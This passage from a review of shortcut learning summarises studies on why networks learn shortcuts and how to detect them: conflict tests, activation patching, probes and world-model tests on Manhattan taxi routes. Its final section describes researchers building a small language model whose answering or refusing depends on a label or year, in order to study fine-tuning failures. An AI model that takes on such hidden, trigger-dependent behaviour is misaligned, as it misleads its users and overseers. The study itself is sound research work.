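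To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, Yang and Park took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another order, or its order with other starting weights, because good results came from particular combinations. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports, from another set of experiments, that starting weights and data order affected out-of-distribution accuracy about equally, often by ten percentage points or more, and did not affect in-distribution accuracy.

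The number of examples in each update may matter too. Training normally uses small random batches, so each update averages over different examples. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) conclude from a theoretical analysis that this randomness favours the intended rule, while updates based on the whole training set favour the shortcut. They assume that the network has already formed separate parts for the two rules. In their experiments with coloured digits, networks learned the colour first and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour.

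A random order mixes misleading and informative examples throughout training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, instead controlled how reliable a misleading cue was at the start of training. Each picture showed one of four shapes covered with one of four textures, and the network had to name the shape. In ordinary training, the texture usually matched the shape. The alternative schedule started with pictures that had random textures. The table gives the results for a small convolutional network.

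| Training | Correct when texture and shape match | Correct when they conflict | Chose the texture's label in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 5.6% | 87.9% |
| Random textures first | 87.7% | 81.2% | 10.2% |

Making the early pictures harder to see helped less if the texture still predicted the answer, so the benefit came from weakening the link between texture and shape, not from making the task harder. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because pictures with random textures are also evidence against the texture rule. To isolate it, the researchers would have to show both networks the same pictures in different orders.

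The benefit can also disappear quickly. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of ten kinds of object and added an artificial texture to each. When the texture matched the object only 10% of the time in early training, no better than chance, accuracy on pictures where texture and object conflicted was 30.5%. When it matched 75% of the time, accuracy was 8.8%. The researchers then continued training on pictures in which the texture was a reliable cue. After one pass through these pictures, the accuracy of the networks that had started with uninformative textures fell from 30.5% to 4.7%. After 48 passes, all the networks chose the texture's label on every conflicting picture, whatever they had seen first.

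## How to find out which mechanism was learned

In Park and colleagues' first experiment, one of the two small networks relied mostly on texture and the other mostly on shape, but they scored almost the same on pictures whose texture matched the shape. Only pictures whose texture and shape conflicted could be used to tell them apart. Such tests use only a network's answers, while other methods use its internal activity, its weights or a record of its training.

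### Breaking down the score

The simplest method is to sort test examples by difficulty and measure accuracy at each level. Saparov and colleagues trained a search network on naive graphs, and it did well on new naive graphs. They found that it failed at lookaheads above 4 only when they broke the results down by lookahead. Experimenters usually have to generate the harder examples themselves.

Breaking down results by difficulty can miss failures with another cause. The network trained on star graphs did well on balanced graphs at both short and long lookaheads but often failed on the easier naive graphs.

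The scoring rule matters too. Ye and colleagues used exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a graph with even one wrong pair of nodes. Take a graph of 20 nodes in which ten links join the nodes into ten separate couples. A rule that never predicts a connection gets 180 of the 190 pairs right, or 95%, but its exact-match score is zero. Exact matching also penalizes networks that are nearly right. A network that got each pair right with an independent probability of 99% would solve only 15% of 20-node graphs. Experimenters also need the score for individual pairs to find where a network goes wrong, because a graph with one error gets the same exact-match score as a graph with a hundred.

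### Inputs on which the rules disagree

A conflict test uses inputs on which a suspected shortcut and the algorithm give different answers. The two-chain and two-clique graphs were such a test for link counting. To build one, an experimenter can take four steps:

1. Write down the suspected shortcut as an exact rule h, alongside the correct answer g.
2. Find valid inputs x for which h(x) ≠ g(x).
3. Keep their other features, such as length, close to those of the training examples, so that these features can't explain a failure.
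4. Add similar inputs on which h and g agree, to check that the network can handle inputs of this kind at all.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes a test of this kind for 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting, meaning that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The table compares these two rules with a third that looks only at the first symbol.

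| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Starts with an opening parenthesis | Kind of string used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `())` | no | no | yes | yes |
| `)()` | no | no | no | yes |
| `())(` | yes | no | yes | no |
| `)()(` | yes | no | no | no |

The last two rows are conflict strings, which a network that counts accepts and a network that checks nesting rejects. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings, but on 1,000 conflict strings they fell into distinct groups. One group counted and another checked nesting, as expected. A third group accepted the strings that started with an opening parenthesis and rejected the others.

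The first-symbol rule is wrong on half of the training strings that have the answer "no", so these networks must have used it only on the conflict strings and not on ordinary ones. These networks all had one layer and had trained without a penalty on large weights. The researchers suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. For part of their training, some of the counting networks also gave answers to the conflict strings that fitted the first-symbol rule.

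If the test had contained only strings like the last one in the table, the first-symbol networks would have appeared to check nesting. Passing a conflict test rules out only the shortcuts that fail it. For example, a network could accept any string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, starts with an opening one and ends with a closing one. This rule is right on every string of up to five symbols and wrong on only one of the 64 strings with six symbols, `())(()`. A conflict test made of short strings would almost certainly not rule it out.

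A larger test can reveal only errors on the kinds of strings it samples. If a network makes no errors on 1,000 random conflict strings, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on strings from the same source is below about 0.3%, but this bound doesn't apply to strings from another source.

Keeping new cues out of a test also takes care. When Saparov and colleagues built their balanced graphs, their first step produced a start node with no incoming links, while every other node had exactly one. A network could have used this pattern, so the nodes and links they added next included a chain leading into the start node.

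### Removing and replacing internal parts

With access to a network's internal activity, experimenters can change one part and see whether the answer changes. In *ablation*, they remove the part's contribution. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list three common versions. If f(x) is a part's activity on input x, the experimenter replaces it with

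- zero,
- its average over a dataset, or
- f(x′), its activity on another input x′.

The third version is activation patching, which replaces a part's activation on one input with its activation on another. Gatmiry and colleagues used ablation when they switched off attention in the second layer of their sorting networks, and it separated two solutions that ordinary tests could not. But ablation removes all the information a part carries, which may be of several kinds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching in most situations. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, patching tests only the information about that difference.

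Suppose we want to know how a network works out the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402. We choose a second sum, 123 + 231 = 354, in which the hundreds digits are the same but no column produces a carry. The first sum is the "clean" input and the second the "corrupted" one. Let D be the network's score for the digit 4 minus its score for the digit 3. The effect of a patch is

e = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

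An effect of 1 means the patched network behaves as it does on the clean input, and 0 means it behaves as it does on the corrupted one. If D is 6 on the clean input, −6 on the corrupted one and 3 after a patch, then e = 9/12 = 0.75. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes about its version of the formula. For example, removing a part that works against the right answer can push the effect above 1.

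Suppose the network has three relevant parts. Part A is active when the tens column sums to 9, and part B is active when the ones column produces a carry. Part C is active when both A and B are, and only C affects the answer directly. The table gives the effect e for patches in each direction.

| Part replaced | Clean activity copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted activity copied into the clean run |
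|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 | 0 |

The first column shows which parts are sufficient to restore the answer, and the second shows which are necessary to keep it. A and B are each necessary, but neither is sufficient. Someone who patched single parts only from the clean run into the corrupted run would find C but miss A and B.

The reverse happens when two parts do the same job. If either part alone can signal the carry, copying the clean activity of one into the corrupted run restores the answer, but corrupting one in the clean run does no damage. Heimersheim and Nanda report that language models contain such backup parts, which become active when the main part fails. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A part can therefore be important even if ablating it has little effect.

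The choice of corrupted input limits what patching can find. If we had used 141 + 251 = 392 instead, the tens column would still sum to 9, so Part A would be active in both runs and patching it would change nothing. The results also apply only to the kinds of input tested.

Cirillo and colleagues used a transformer that classifies recordings from pictures of their frequencies. They ran it on the sound of rain but replaced the output of the small network in its first layer with its output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. The same replacement in the second or third layer also changed the answer. This shows that the early layers carry enough information to determine the answer, but it doesn't show what rule they apply to the sound.

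The measure of success can also change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer measuring score differences rather than probabilities, because adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, measuring probabilities instead of score differences made one position in the prompt look more important for recalling facts.

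Patching every part separately takes one run of the network per part. A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, multiplies the change in each part's activity by the rate at which a measure M of the output responds to it:

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f) · (f(x′) − f(x)).

This method needs only two runs and one gradient calculation, however many parts the network has. But it assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate, which may not hold for large changes.

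### Comparing the weights with known components

Ablation and patching test a network on particular inputs, but its weights are the same for every input. If theory predicts the weights for both the algorithm and the shortcut, an experimenter can measure from the network's weights how much of each it contains.

Ye and colleagues did this for graph connectivity by fitting the sum of a local part, aI, and a global part, bJ, to each n × n block of weights. In the best fit, b is the average of the off-diagonal entries, and a is the average of the diagonal entries minus b.

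For example, suppose an 8 × 8 block averages 1.0 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The squared entries of the local part sum to 8 × 0.9² = 6.48, and those of the global part sum to 64 × 0.1² = 0.64. If we ignore the overlap between the two parts on the diagonal, the local channel's share is 6.48/7.12, or 91%.

This method can reveal a weak shortcut that has not yet caused any errors. But it requires knowing both components in advance, and it can't explain whatever fits neither. It also depends on the network's simplified design. In an ordinary transformer, the same computation may be spread over several sets of weights.

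### Reconstructing a computation step by step

Saparov and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require knowing the algorithm in advance. It builds a diagram of how information travels through the network on a given input, called a computation graph, in five steps:

1. Run the network on one input and record its activity, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight of the final token, first to zero and then to the largest value in its row. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than 0.4, mark the weight as important. The second change is necessary because some tokens attend to every other token except one, and the exception carries the information.
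3. Repeat this in the earlier layers. Here a weight is also important if changing it noticeably alters one of the important weights in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important weight depends on. Replace a node's name in the input with an unused name, or blank out a position, and check whether the two tokens still match as before. The earlier attention weights stay fixed during this check, so that it measures only the current layer.
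5. Work upwards from the first layer, where each token contains only its own name and position. An attention step is explained if its two tokens already contain everything it depends on. The receiving token then contains the relevant information from both. At the end, discard every step that has no explained route to the answer.

For instance, an attention step in the second layer might copy information from node 3's token to node 1's token, and depend on both tokens containing the name "3". If a first-layer step has already copied that name to node 1's token, that explains the second step. After the second step, node 1's token also has the information from node 3's token, such as the fact that node 3 leads to node 5.

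The researchers then checked whether the reconstructed steps matched path merging, the parallel algorithm in which each node collects a growing set of reachable nodes. They counted an input as explained only if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the correct path to the final token. They analysed 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. Path merging explained almost all of them in the networks that had learned the task and did not appear in an untrained network with random weights. This control is important because a flexible method might find the expected pattern in any network.

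The evidence that the network uses path merging is stronger than the evidence that it uses nothing else. When Saparov and colleagues looked for path merging, they kept only attention steps that were merges or copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal. They acknowledge that on some inputs the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging.

The method also requires a lot of compute. A six-layer network with 128 input tokens has 98,304 attention weights for each input, and the number of runs grows with this figure times the number of names and positions to test.

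### A readable value may have no effect

A way to look inside that takes less work is to train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts some value from a network's internal activity. Even if a probe can read the carry from an addition network, for example, the network may not use the carry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the value, and that later layers may never use the value.

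Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) demonstrate this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with two networks. One is a small transformer that predicts the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. The ideal predictor for this process tracks the probability of each state. The other network is the language model Llama-2-7B, which they probed for people's birth years. For each network, they compared an ordinary probe with one that had a penalty on large weights. They then changed the network's activity along the direction each probe found and checked whether the output changed as it should.

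| Network | Probe | Error in reading the value | Error in the output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Ordinary | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | With penalty | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | With penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |

The ordinary probes read the values more accurately, but changing the activity along their directions had almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, the error was 13.7 without any change to the activity.

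To explain this, they divide the network's activity into uncorrelated directions. The weight that a probe gives to each direction is

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the value, v is its variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose that one direction has c = 1 and v = 4, and another, which hardly varies, has c = 0.001 and v = 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.1.

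Testing a probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. In Llama-2-7B, the ordinary probe did worse than the other probe on new names, but in the small transformer, the ordinary probe was still about ten times more accurate at reading the probabilities on new sequences. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on the output. Even then, the better probe only halved the error in Llama-2-7B.

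Other studies found the same gap in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the internal features a probe relies on do not drive the model's behaviour, although some do. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning. An exploratory intervention greatly changed which answer a model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

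### Parts that behave differently on other inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* used attention patterns to help predict how networks that classified parentheses would behave on a new distribution. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where more parentheses have closed than opened. In some networks, an attention head gave these positions consistently more or consistently less attention than other positions. Networks with such a head on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on conflict strings.

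Making all the attention uniform tests whether these heads carry out the nesting rule. Networks whose heads always favoured the rule-breaking positions did worse on conflict strings, as expected. But networks with another type of head, whose preference depended on the last symbol's position, did better with uniform attention, so these heads interfered with the use of the nesting rule even though they were a sign of it.

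On ordinary strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across networks, the damage on ordinary strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the damage on conflict strings. A quarter of the heads of the second type also changed their preference on conflict strings. The researchers suggest that networks have backup parts that work on familiar inputs and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. An experimenter who tested only ordinary strings could wrongly dismiss a part that matters on other inputs.

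The predictions also relied on hundreds of networks whose behaviour on conflict strings was already known, and no such population exists for a single large model.

### Checking the intermediate steps

If an algorithm has known intermediate states, an experimenter can compare them with the network's own. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) does this for insertion sort, which takes the numbers in a list one at a time and moves each to the left until it is in place. In 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, for example, the 3 swaps with the 6 and then with the 4, and stops after the 2.

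They trained the standard network from CLRS, a benchmark for networks that imitate textbook algorithms. The network has one node for each number and updates all the nodes repeatedly, and every node can exchange information with every other. Training penalizes errors in the final answer and in the predicted intermediate states, which the benchmark calls hints:

L = L_output + the sum of L_hint over all steps.

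The first diagnostic was to record the two parts of this loss separately. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss hardly changed. The network's accuracy at predicting a typical hint also stayed low throughout.

For the second diagnostic, Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran the network on 64 lists of 16 numbers. They took its internal state after each step and passed it through the part of the network that normally produces the final answer. This gave the fully sorted list in 13 cases after three steps, in 32 after four, and in 52 after ten. Insertion sort finished after 14 steps on five of the lists and after 15 on the other 59. After four steps, it had put only the first five numbers in order.

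The network was therefore not following insertion sort, even though training had penalized it for departing from the procedure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this a shortcut, but this report uses the word only for methods that give wrong answers on some valid lists. A network in which all the numbers can interact at once might sort them correctly in fewer steps than insertion sort. The two diagnostics don't identify the method this network used. The researchers also note that the diagnostics applied the output part at steps where the network doesn't normally use it.

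To fix this, they designed a network that has little freedom to depart from the procedure. They arranged the numbers in a chain in which only neighbours can swap. Each position has one of six labels, such as "the number being inserted" or "the number to its left". After every step, the network has to convert its internal state back into these labels, so it can't carry other information forward. It receives the result of each comparison between neighbours and learns when to swap them and how to update the labels. An extra node collects information from the whole chain and passes it to every position, because positions far from an insertion would otherwise get no signal that it has finished.

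After training only on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, and its labels were correct at every step. A random list of 16 numbers takes 60 swaps on average and a list of 128 takes 4,064, so the network had learned rules it could apply far more times than in training.

But this success depended on a further training signal for the extra node, which marked whether the current insertion had finished. Without it, the network sorted none of the lists, even those of 16 numbers, although it had the necessary information. The labels make the mechanism easy to check, but the researchers had to build much of insertion sort into the network and its training, which is possible only when someone already knows the algorithm.

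### Warning signs during training

Someone without out-of-distribution examples to test a network may still have a record of its training. Monin (2026) tested whether this record shows signs of a shortcut before its effects appear, in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*.

Small convolutional networks learned to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. In every training picture, a coloured pixel in the corner also indicated the correct group. The out-of-distribution pictures were the same but without the pixel. In many runs, accuracy on the two kinds of picture rose together before a gap opened. Monin defined the start of the gap as the first step at which the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points and also did so in at least 81 of the next 90 steps.

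At each step, a predictor had to judge whether the gap would open within the next 200 steps. It used nine quantities:

- the loss and accuracy on the current training examples
- the size of the gradient and of the weights
- how far the weights had moved since the previous step and since the start
- the network's average confidence, its confidence when it was right, and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty

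The predictor received each quantity's current value and its average, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps, 36 numbers in all. It combined them by logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability. Half the test cases came shortly before a gap and half came earlier, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Monin also applied the predictor, without retraining it, to a simpler kind of network with no convolutional layers.

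| Information available to the predictor | Convolutional networks | Simpler networks |
|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
| Weights and gradients only | 65% | 38% |
| Training time only | 50% | 50% |

In two further sets of convolutional networks, the full predictor was right 72% and 71% of the time. In runs where no gap appeared, the full predictor, which also used the recent history, gave false warnings at about 3% of the steps, compared with 75% to 82% for a version that used only the current values.

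These results cover a narrow case. The predictor forecasts when a gap in accuracy will open, not how large it will become or which rule the network has learned. The pixel matched the answer perfectly, all the networks were small, and Monin left out runs with fewer than 500 steps before the gap opened. A gap opened in every usable run with the simpler networks, so the predictor's rate of false warnings for them is unknown. The predictor never used pictures without the pixel, but Monin needed them to mark when the gap opened in the runs used to train it. To build a similar predictor for another task, a developer would need earlier runs with a known shortcut and a test that exposes it.

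## What shortcuts do when the inputs change

The size of the accuracy gap, which Monin's predictor could not forecast, depends on which inputs the network gets wrong and how common they are in use. Suppose we sort the inputs into kinds. If p(k) is the share of inputs of kind k, and e(k) is the network's error rate on that kind, then its total error is

E = the sum of p(k) × e(k) over all kinds.

After training, the network no longer changes. As long as the inputs within each kind stay the same, its error rate on each kind stays the same too, and a distribution shift changes only the shares. For example, take a rule that is always wrong on one kind of input and right on everything else:

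| | Error rate | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs where the rule works | 0% | 99% | 40% |
| Inputs where the rule fails | 100% | 1% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the rule | | 99% | 40% |

The formula also implies that the total error can't grow more than w-fold if no kind of input becomes more than w times as common. In the table, the difficult kind becomes 60 times as common and the error grows from 1% to 60%. There is no such limit for a kind that never occurred in training, because errors on it add nothing to the training loss.

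A shortcut does no harm if the inputs it gets wrong never appear. For example, a rule that looks back three columns for a carry always works for someone who adds only three-digit numbers. A shift in the inputs can even make a shortcut more accurate, since the rule in the table would always be right if the difficult kind of input disappeared. If the difficult inputs are rare, the risk depends on how much harm each error does and on who chooses the inputs, because an opponent who knows the shortcut can choose only inputs on which it fails.

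### Length, structure and cues

A change in length introduces inputs longer than any in training. It can also change how common familiar features are. For example, the longer lists given to the sorting networks had more closely spaced numbers.

Inputs can change in structure without changing in size. The two ten-node chains had as many nodes as the connectivity networks' training graphs, but linking nodes at random almost never produces such chains.

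The link between a cue and the answer can change even when all the inputs look familiar. In ordinary training, the picture networks saw many shapes with the matching texture and a few without it, and the conflict test used only shapes without it. Similarly, the networks that added and subtracted numbers without tracing the variables did worse on problems with more subtracted variables.

A developer can sometimes predict the effect of a change in a cue. If the original test set contains enough examples where the cue is misleading, the developer can measure the error on them and put the new shares into the formula. The test set may contain no examples with greater lengths or new structures, and then the developer can't measure the error on them.

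The formula doesn't cover changes in the correct answers. If a street closes, an exact algorithm for the old street map will also give wrong directions.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained a start, a destination, a list of moves such as "north" or "southeast", and an end marker. The networks learned to predict the next item and never received a map. The researchers compared three training sets:

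- the shortest routes between pairs of intersections
- "noisy" shortest routes, which they calculated after randomly changing the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic
- random walks through the streets.

All three networks did well on the usual tests. The next move they predicted as most likely was legal almost every time, and 96% to 99% of the routes they generated between new pairs of intersections were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

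Legal moves are weak evidence, however. In a game where players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used stricter tests. The *compression* test checked whether the network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination was also the same. A continuation counted as accepted if the network gave every move in it a probability of at least 1%. The *distinction* test compared two different situations and checked whether the network accepted the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

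They also introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with the legal move it ranked lowest, provided the destination was still reachable. The table gives the test scores, where 1 is perfect, and the share of routes that were valid at different detour rates.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
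| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-route network's results are close to what we would expect if a single detour were enough to ruin a route. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of becoming a detour, 68% of 38-move routes will have no detours, and at that rate 66% of the network's routes were valid. With a 10% chance, only 2% of 38-move routes will have no detours, and 6% of the network's routes were valid. The difference could be because some routes are shorter and so more likely to have no detours.

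A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the shortest-route network's training data included no detours, while the random walks included many. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the random-walk network was larger and trained on 91 million routes, compared with only 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. These differences probably don't explain the whole result. The noisy-route network was as large as the random-walk network and trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route network did.

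Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. When they replaced some of the networks' moves, the network trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on synthetic games remained almost perfect.

They also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They collected its routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and used an algorithm that added false streets only when the true ones did not fit the routes. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was far from having recovered the street map.

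### An accurate map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they found a direction in that activity that indicated the taxi was there. They could use these directions to read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

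The network also used this information. When the researchers replaced one intersection's direction with another's, the network usually chose the move that was right for the new position. They could also use the network's activity to predict where a legal move would lead, with 89.2% accuracy.

The shortest-route network had no such map. The researchers could reliably read the taxi's position at only 12.7% of intersections, and their predictions of where a move would lead were 23.5% accurate. The noisy-route network gave similarly poor results. The original conclusion therefore holds for these two networks, but the random-walk network had learned an accurate map and sometimes lost track of its position on it.

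The directions for different intersections overlap because the network fits about 4,500 of them into a space with far fewer dimensions. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the network may output a move that is legal only there. Many of these confusions are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

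The signal was especially weak late in a ride if the destination was still far away. The rides for the map reconstruction typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. Beckmann and colleagues looked at moments when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the longer test rides, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves in the test.

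By these figures, an illegal move was about 24 times as likely at these moments as at others. If we keep both error rates but return these moments to their 0.1% share, the overall rate of illegal moves falls by 54%. The increase in their share therefore accounts for about half of the illegal moves in the test.

To test their explanation, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With frequent detours, the share that reached the destination rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak signal does not fully explain the failures on those rides. The researchers suggest training on more rides that are long and still far from the destination, but have not tested this.

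Their results also show that a low compression score can reflect errors during a long continuation rather than confusion about where two routes end. When they kept pairs of routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the network's position at the end of the two routes was correct in 99.8% of cases. The 1% threshold also matters, because a single unlikely move is enough to reject a continuation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences and needs no such threshold.

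### Skills learned out of order

Zhao and colleagues attribute some failures under distribution shift to the order in which a network learned its skills, which can make those skills interfere with each other. Their addition networks learned the highest digit first, and they attribute this to the statistics of the training sums.

When random numbers are added, a large hundreds digit in one number makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely. But the last digit of one number doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, because the other numbers can shift it to any value with equal probability. It helps only when combined with the carry. For example, if one of two last digits is 1 and adding them produces a carry, the other must be 9 and the sum must end in 0.

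If this explanation is right, a network that can't learn the highest digit should have trouble with the others. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, and the network failed to learn the lower digits. Networks that wrote the lowest digit first also failed to learn the lower digits when the answers were correct but training ignored errors in the thousands digit.

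Yet this unusual order did little harm when the inputs changed. The researchers tested trained networks on sums with the largest possible carries, on numbers with the same first two digits, and on sums close to a multiple of 1,000. Networks that added two numbers got at least 98% of each kind right, and those that added four got at least 95%.

Sorting was less robust. A network trained on lists of four random numbers from 0 to 9999 sorted new lists of the same kind perfectly. But it got less than 10% right when each number in the list had a different number of digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. Only about one random list in 57,000 is like this, so failing on all of them would lower the network's accuracy on random lists by less than 0.002 percentage points.

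Zhao and colleagues then trained networks on lists with more variety in the lengths of the numbers and more numbers that were close together. To look for interference, they compared lists in which two digit positions imply different orders with lists in which they imply the same order. For 6589 and 6682, sorting by the hundreds digit puts 6589 first, but sorting by the units digit puts 6682 first. For 6582 and 6689, sorting by either digit puts 6582 first. The network wrote numbers that mixed the digits of two inputs in 6.6% of the conflicting lists and 3.6% of the lists without a conflict. On ordinary lists, its total error rate was 1.7%.

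Networks trained on a simpler task, comparing two numbers, first learned to handle pairs such as 9157 and 1157. Learning to answer "equal" when the digits matched then made them worse at these pairs for a while.

These results support the idea that skills compete, but they don't show that the order of learning causes the errors. Showing that would require comparing these networks with others that learned the same skills one after another.

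They also tested ten open language models from 2024, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, on school mathematics problems. When they added one to six extra purchases to a problem about a shop's sales, for example, all the models did worse as the sums got longer, often leaving out a term or counting one twice. Occasional slips in a correct procedure could explain these errors as well as a shortcut could.

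### Does further training repair a shortcut?

Training the network further on the inputs it gets wrong may improve its performance on those inputs without teaching it a rule that also works on others.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems to examine what a network transfers from one task to another. The transformer predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on a planet, which depends only on the masses of the planet and its star and the distance between them.

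The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers to find the law that the network's predictions followed. It found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. The further training did not turn what the transformer had learned about orbits into a general law of gravity.

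Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a more extreme case, in which further training mostly changes how often a model uses each of its existing behaviours. They call such a behaviour a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability for every answer y to every prompt x. In their idealized version, the model is a mixture of N policies,

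π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x),

where the weights w add up to one. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training prompts, the model earns w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N. The researchers proved that if training can change only the weights, the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. What the winning policy does on other prompts has no effect on the outcome.

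### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. The prompts were multiple-choice science questions labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model responded as each character about half the time.

Suppose each character gets 60% of the questions right under its own label. The model then scores about 30% under each label. If further training makes it always answer as Alice, it scores 60% under label A and 0% under label B.

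The experiment came close to this. The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. They attribute the high starting scores to always taking the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy under label A rose from 30% to 60%.

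The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and refuse questions with label A. In a version of the model with 27 billion weights, training on label A raised accuracy under that label from 46% to 92%, and accuracy under label B again fell to zero.

The effect also occurs without explicit labels. In another experiment, one character answered the science questions and the other answered questions about short reading passages. Training on the reading questions raised accuracy on them from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on the science questions fell from 37% to zero.

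The researchers also tested repeated updates. They labelled questions with years and trained a model on three policies. Each policy answered questions up to its cutoff year, which was 2024, 2025 or 2026, and refused later ones. At first, the model mostly used the 2024 policy. Training on 2025 questions shifted it to the 2025 policy, and training on 2026 questions then shifted it to the 2026 policy. Each update fixed the failures for the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. None of the three policies answered those questions, so changing the weights could not have helped.

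Barzdukas and colleagues describe their constructions as deliberately simple and artificial, and don't expect close resemblance to natural failures. They had to build the policies into the model before reinforcement learning could select one. The experiments show that further training can work this way, but not how often it does.

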